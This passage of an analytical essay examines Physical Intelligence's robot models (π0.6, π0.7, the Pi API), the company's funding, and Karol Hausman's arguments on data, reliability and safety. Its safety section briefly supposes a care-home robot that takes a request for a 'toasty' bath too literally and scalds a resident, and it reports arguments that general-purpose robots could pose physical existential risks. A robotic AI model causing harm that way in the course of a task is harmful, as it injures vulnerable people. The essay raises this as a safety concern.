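Ultra's robot worked through a full packing shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, as in Weave's figures, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Levine gave 92% autonomy for Weave's laundry robot and 165 packed items per hour (about one every 22 seconds) for the warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Ultra's account gives no rate for human packers, so it is hard to say how competitive the robot is.

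Both partners tested adding their own data to the general first stage of training as well as to the fine-tuning. For Weave, this cut human interventions per load of laundry by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra's throughput also rose. The results support Physical Intelligence's strategy of pooling data from many users, but they also mean that the general model was not good enough for these jobs without the partners' data.

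These accounts are more useful than another laboratory test because the robots were handling real orders and laundry. But they are weak independent evidence because both partners have a commercial interest in the technology and the accounts appeared on Physical Intelligence's website. They also describe π0.6 fine-tuned on demonstrations, so they don't confirm the gains from reinforcement learning in π∗0.6.

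### π0.7 and a new pair of arms

π∗0.6 needed a separately trained version for each task. In April 2026, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, presented a single model that did about as well as those specialists at making espresso, and completed more boxes and loads of laundry per hour.

The model has about 5 billion parameters, including an action expert of 860 million. The main change was to its instructions, which in training describe the robot's performance as well as its task: how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether that part of the attempt contained a mistake. When the robot is working, the instructions specify a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. This extends the positive and negative labels of π∗0.6.

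These descriptions let the team train on failures and on attempts by older models, including the practised specialists. In a laundry test, the researchers started with the best 30% of the demonstrations and gradually added worse ones. The model kept improving when trained with the descriptions but could get worse without them, presumably because it copied the bad folding along with the good.

A separate image generator can also give the robot a picture of what its cameras should show a few seconds later. The instruction "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, but a picture can show the gripper's position. The pictures were crucial in a test where the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on moving it from the fridge to the microwave.

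π0.7's best-known result is folding shirts on a pair of UR5e arms, industrial arms much longer and heavier than those in most of the company's data. The team had used UR5e arms for other tasks but had never collected folding data on the pair. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. It also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas human operators of the smaller arms often tilt the gripper.

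For comparison, the researchers asked ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, to fold shirts on the same arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. Their lead was somewhat larger when measured by the share of the task completed, at 90.9% against 85.6%. The comparison is fair for a first try, but people are slower and clumsier operating an unfamiliar robot than using their hands, and the operators would probably have improved with practice.

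π0.7 could also do some simple new chores on request, such as scooping rice into a cooker. Longer ones were too hard without help. To load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person had to talk the robot through the steps, such as "open the air fryer". The team then used records of this coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. After that, the robot did the task alone about as well as with a coach, and nobody had to steer its arms to teach it.

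It is unclear how new these tasks were. Similar kitchen appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that there is too much training data for them to say definitively which tasks it includes. They put the success rate at 60 to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, compared with more than 90% for many familiar ones. At 80%, a robot would still fail on one shirt in five, so a business would need to train the model further for its own job or keep a person on call.

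### Selling access to the models

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of the Pi API, a service for outside developers. Customers upload data from their own robots, fine-tune a model on the company's computers, and run it over the internet. The robot has to keep moving while it waits for a reply. The team had already worked on this problem by simulating delays of up to 240 milliseconds when training π0.7.

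The service fits the company's plan to supply the model and leave particular uses to others. In its launch post, quoted in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), the company argued that construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each require "an entire company".

Investors have funded the work so far. The company raised $70 million in March 2024 and $400 million that November, according to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence*. It raised another $600 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $5.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025). Dina, citing a later Bloomberg report, writes that a round earlier in 2026 valued the company at $11.5 billion and that it was in talks in October to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of about $20 billion.

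People familiar with those talks said the company had no revenue yet. Ultra says its robots earn money, but evidently little or none of it had reached Physical Intelligence. Skild AI, a competitor that also makes software for many kinds of robot, said in September that its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year, though investors had valued it at only $14 billion in January. Physical Intelligence had apparently not closed the $20 billion round by early December 2026.

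## What Hausman argues about robots, data and safety

In several interviews, Hausman has defended the decision to build a general model before a product. The most detailed is Sequoia Capital's, published on 6 January 2026. Sequoia is an investor in Physical Intelligence, although one of its partners, Alfred Lin, asked the hardest question of the conversation. Hausman and Lachy Groom gave an earlier interview in April 2025. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) summarizes that interview, but often attributes remarks to the team rather than to either man.

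### Intelligence and touch

Hausman argues that robots are limited by their intelligence, not their hardware. In January 2026 he pointed out that more than a decade earlier, robots controlled remotely by people could already clean an entire house. The arms and grippers were good enough, so he reasoned that robots must have lacked the intelligence to use them. He agreed that better hands may eventually let robots do more, but said that even simple robots don't yet perform as well on their own as they do with a human operator.

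This argument is convincing only for jobs that a teleoperator can do, and it doesn't account for speed. If a robot under human control needs all day to clean a house, its hardware can do the work but may be too slow for a business.

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that robots mostly lack. Brooks is a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. He notes that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration he describes from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

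Brooks also disputes the usual explanation of why end-to-end learning worked so well elsewhere. Speech recognition engineers split the sound into frequency bands before any learning starts. Image networks are structured to recognise a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture. In both cases, people already had good ways to record the signal and play it back. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so a robot that learns only from video lacks some of the data it needs.

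A partial test came within months. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, had proposed 15 household challenges for robots, some of which he thought would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence tried them with a model based on π0.6, fine-tuned on under nine hours of data for most tasks. Its robots completed 11 of the 15, according to *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a 2026 interview with Holson in Scientific American. They used a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors. Cameras on their wrists showed how the gripper's rubber fingers and the objects bent, and the network could judge the force from that. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" robots of this kind.

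The results were far from reliable, with an average success rate of 52% in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). For comparison, the team fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, and it never completed a task. That supports Hausman, because the better-trained model did much better on the same robot. But more training wouldn't have solved the two top-level tasks that the company missed, because its hardware couldn't do them. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool.

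Data can sometimes make up for a missing sense. In the Sequoia interview, Hausman's colleague Tobias Springenberg described a robot that pressed coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. The human demonstrators had only been trying to flatten them. After 30 to 50 attempts with human corrections, the robot pressed much more gently.

Cameras are less useful where they can't see the contact. Replying to a reader, Brooks gave the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and recognising objects by feel. In The Generalist's 2026 interview, Hausman discussed how to compensate for missing senses, so he presumably accepts that touch matters for some tasks. He seems to be right that intelligence was the main obstacle to folding laundry and tidying kitchens. But Brooks was writing about companies such as Tesla and Figure, which want humanoid robots to do everything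 human hands can do, and his objection is much stronger against that goal.

### Simulation and data from deployed robots

If robots lack intelligence, they need data to learn it from. Simulation is the cheapest source, and it has worked well for walking. Hausman argued in April 2025 and January 2026 that it works much less well for handling objects. Engineers can simulate walking mainly by modeling the robot's own body, which they only have to do once, but to simulate housework they would have to model every object the robot might touch, including how a sponge compresses and how a sheet folds.

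Springenberg gave the example of a robot whose job was to fold cardboard boxes for chocolates. A new shipment arrived with badly cut perforations, so the flat sheets stuck together and the robot sometimes put two on the table at once. It learned to separate them. A simulator that supplied one clean sheet at a time would not have produced this problem.

Still, simulation has helped robots learn to handle objects in Hausman's own research. Google's waste-sorting robots could sort most misplaced items after training in simulation alone, though real-world practice improved them. Hausman describes the present as a "bootstrap phase", in which a company should use any data that helps, including simulation and videos of people.

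Skild AI, a competitor, relies much more heavily on simulation and human videos, and adds data from real robots later. No public test compares the two companies' models on the same tasks with the same robots, so it is unclear which approach works better. Skild's revenue doesn't settle the question either, because the reported total isn't broken down by task. Some of it could come from robots that mostly move around, and both sides agree that simulation works for teaching movement of that kind.

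Hausman expects the bootstrap phase to end when robots are good enough to do paid work. Customers would then cover the cost of collecting data, making it "basically negative", and better models would lead to more deployments and more data. He thinks deployed robots will eventually be a much bigger source of data than the internet. The quantities are plausible, since a thousand robots working ten hours a day would record 10,000 hours daily, about as much as π0's entire robot training set.

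More data may not be enough, however. A thousand robots packing similar parcels could produce a huge amount of data that is of little use in a kitchen. Hausman said that performance on the π∗0.6 tasks levelled off when the team kept collecting the same kind of demonstrations. He also said researchers don't yet know how to measure variety in the data. It is unclear, for instance, whether picking up one glass in ten ways teaches a robot more than picking up ten different glasses. In the TBPN Digest summary, the team makes a similar point about quantity by saying that Waymo outperforms Tesla with far fewer vehicles on the road.

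Data from deployed robots has already helped Weave and Ultra, but each partner's data improved the robots only at that partner's own job. Hausman's argument depends on data from the laundromat also making a robot better in the warehouse or in somebody's home. Springenberg said that practice at one task didn't yet improve another, though he expected some transfer between similar movements as the data grew.

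### When to choose a product

When Sequoia's interviewers asked what the company would sell, Hausman answered, "we don't know yet". He said that robotics start-ups often begin with a general technology, then choose one application and cut corners to make it work. They build special-purpose solutions, and soon they make only warehouse picking robots, for example. He didn't want to choose between selling models, selling robots and offering a complete service until the technology was more mature.

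This is in tension with his argument about data, because robots collect deployment data only once somebody has a use for them, and a narrow product is usually the quickest way to reach that point. Waiting protects the general model but delays the experience that should improve it. His co-founder Sergey Levine described the trade-off in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine said that the more narrowly a company defines the robot's job, the sooner the robot can start work in the real world.

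Physical Intelligence has tried to avoid choosing between specialising and training a shared model by training the model itself and letting partners such as Weave and Ultra specialise. Nine months after Hausman said it was too early to choose a business model, the company opened the Pi API and so chose, at least provisionally, to be a model provider.

Skild AI is the most obvious challenge to his caution. Its ambitions are just as general, yet it already has revenue and Physical Intelligence reportedly has none. Dina reports revenue of $100 million a year for Skild, but that figure is projected from a recent period, and a single month of about $8.3 million would be enough to produce it. Even so, Skild apparently found many paying customers without narrowing its ambitions.

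Skild might still narrow its work under pressure from those customers, as Hausman warns, and the effect would take years to see. But his argument leaves out a benefit of revenue, which is that customers who pay and then renew provide evidence that the robot is worth its cost. Physical Intelligence has to rely on its partners for that evidence.

### Five failures a day

Lin's difficult question was how long a robot for every application would take, given how long self-driving cars, a single application, had taken. He said he had first heard about self-driving cars in 2009 or 2010, in a talk by Sebastian Thrun, one of the field's pioneers. In 2025 the cars could barely make the trip from San Francisco to Sequoia's office, and they had to use local roads instead of the freeway.

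Hausman replied that many robot jobs don't need the reliability of driving. At 95%, he said, "you're totally fine" for many tasks, and nobody would mind if a robot folded every hundredth piece of laundry badly. (One bad item in a hundred is 99% reliability, so his example is five times more demanding than his figure.)

The difference is large for a robot that does 100 tasks a day. The last column assumes that failures are independent of each other.

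| Success rate per task | Average failures a day | Chance of a day without failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

At a 95% success rate, the robot would fail about 1,800 times a year, or about five times a day. If each failure is a badly folded shirt that takes a minute to fix, the owner loses five minutes a day and probably keeps the robot. If one failure in a hundred breaks something, the robot will break something about every 20 days. The packing robots handle 165 items an hour, so at the same success rate they would fail roughly every seven minutes, and a person would have to be available almost constantly.

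What counts as a task also matters. A chore with ten steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds only 60% of the time if the robot can't recover from mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count individual movements instead. A robot that gets 99% of its 10,000 daily movements right makes 100 mistakes a day.

Hausman's 95% is lower than the figure his company had given for homes. In April 2025, the team put the threshold for consumer use at 98% to 99%, with a teleoperator finishing the job when the robot failed. The two figures are compatible if 95% applies to less demanding places, such as businesses with staff nearby, but his laundry example was set in a home.

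Levine has made a better argument for expecting robots to spread faster than self-driving cars. Most people would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, he told Patel, but nobody would let a child learn to drive alone. A robot that drops a shirt can pick it up, finish the job and learn from the mistake, while a car often can't undo its mistakes. A robot's ability to notice and repair its failures therefore matters most, and a success rate alone doesn't measure that.

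Hausman also said that today's models start with common sense that was not available to the car companies of 2009. He had expected it to take about five years to put a robot to valuable commercial use, but the company had done so about two months before the interview, less than two years after its founding.

That is good evidence that the first useful deployments came sooner than experts expected, but weaker evidence about when robots will work without people ready to help. Self-driving cars also had an impressive early period, but learning to deal with rare events was slow. Springenberg said in the same interview that many robot applications still have a "really, really long tail" of things that can go wrong. Holson also compared robots to self-driving cars in Scientific American, noting that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

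The forecasts have become shorter, though they still differ. In April 2025 Hausman's team thought a 15-year path like that of self-driving cars was realistic. Later that year, Levine's median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself was five years. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Hausman's five-year error should probably lower confidence in the longer estimates, but it doesn't mean the remaining work will go equally fast.

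### Safety and open weights

Hausman has said less about safety than about data. In January 2026 he told Sequoia that some tasks can fail catastrophically, and that homes require a lot of generalisation and raise privacy and safety concerns. He said these may not be the best places to deploy robots yet, but he expects the range of suitable places to grow as the models improve.

Those concerns would be hard to avoid even in the team's earlier idea for home robots. According to TBPN Digest, the team found it most compelling to have robots fold laundry, prepare meals and tidy while people slept. Failures would then be low-stakes and wouldn't interrupt anyone's day. That is reasonable for laundry, but a mistake with a hot stove is more dangerous when everyone is asleep. A teleoperator who stepped in to help would also need to see inside the home at night through the robot's cameras. Hausman names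 privacy as a problem but doesn't explain how he would solve it.

He presents the release of model weights partly as a way to test the models. He told Sequoia Capital that nobody can fully predict what a model can do before trying it, and that the company doesn't want to be the only one testing. Outside users have applied its models to driving, surgical robots and agriculture, among other things. The company learned from this that the models are more widely useful than he expected.

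But a failure in driving or surgery can be catastrophic. An experiment with a surgical robot in a laboratory may be harmless, and Hausman didn't say that anyone had used the models on patients. Once the weights are public, however, the company can't withdraw them or require users to report accidents. It has more control over the Pi API, because those models run on its own computers and it can refuse customers.

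Hausman and his colleague Michael Equi also discussed open models in an undated talk for the investment firm Peak XV. According to the firm's summary, *Physical Intelligence: Building the Foundation Model for Powering Robots*, the talk covered why the industry is moving so fast that accidents will probably come before the technology is ready. This is the most direct warning associated with him, but the summary doesn't quote him or include any proposal for preventing the accidents.

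Hausman also hasn't explained where fixed limits on a robot's actions belong in an end-to-end system. The waste robots at Google had hand-written limits on the arm's reach and force. Hausman now argues against combining learning with built-in rules. He told Sequoia that attempts to put known physics into a network seem to limit what it can learn. He was talking about how robots acquire skills, so he may well support separate limits on force and speed.

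Safety also depends on the hardware. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because its legs can strike someone with great force if it falls. Physical Intelligence mostly uses fixed arms and wheeled robots, which avoid this danger. The danger would return if a customer ran the same model on a walking humanoid, even if the model completed every task.

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots make beds, fetch water for residents' pills and hand them hot coffee. In one caption, someone asks for a bath, "nice and toasty". A robot that took this too literally could scald a frail person, and the bath would still count as a success if only task completion were measured. Hausman's remarks on reliability are about robots that fail to do what someone asked. He doesn't discuss when a robot should question or refuse a request,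 what error rate is acceptable around vulnerable people, or who is responsible when one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds the robot.

*The case for physical AI safety* points out that companies have a strong commercial reason to fix ordinary failures, because people won't buy robots that keep breaking things. That reason is weaker when a robot harms someone other than the buyer, or causes harm by doing exactly what its user intended. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson also argue that powerful AI models in general-purpose robots could bring physical versions of the existential risks that AI safety researchers study in language models.

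Hausman doesn't appear to have taken a public position on those existential risks, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), military robots or regulation. He may have said more about employment, since PrometheusRoot's profile of him lists a 2026 appearance on the podcast *The Current*, in an episode called "The robots are here, will they replace us?"
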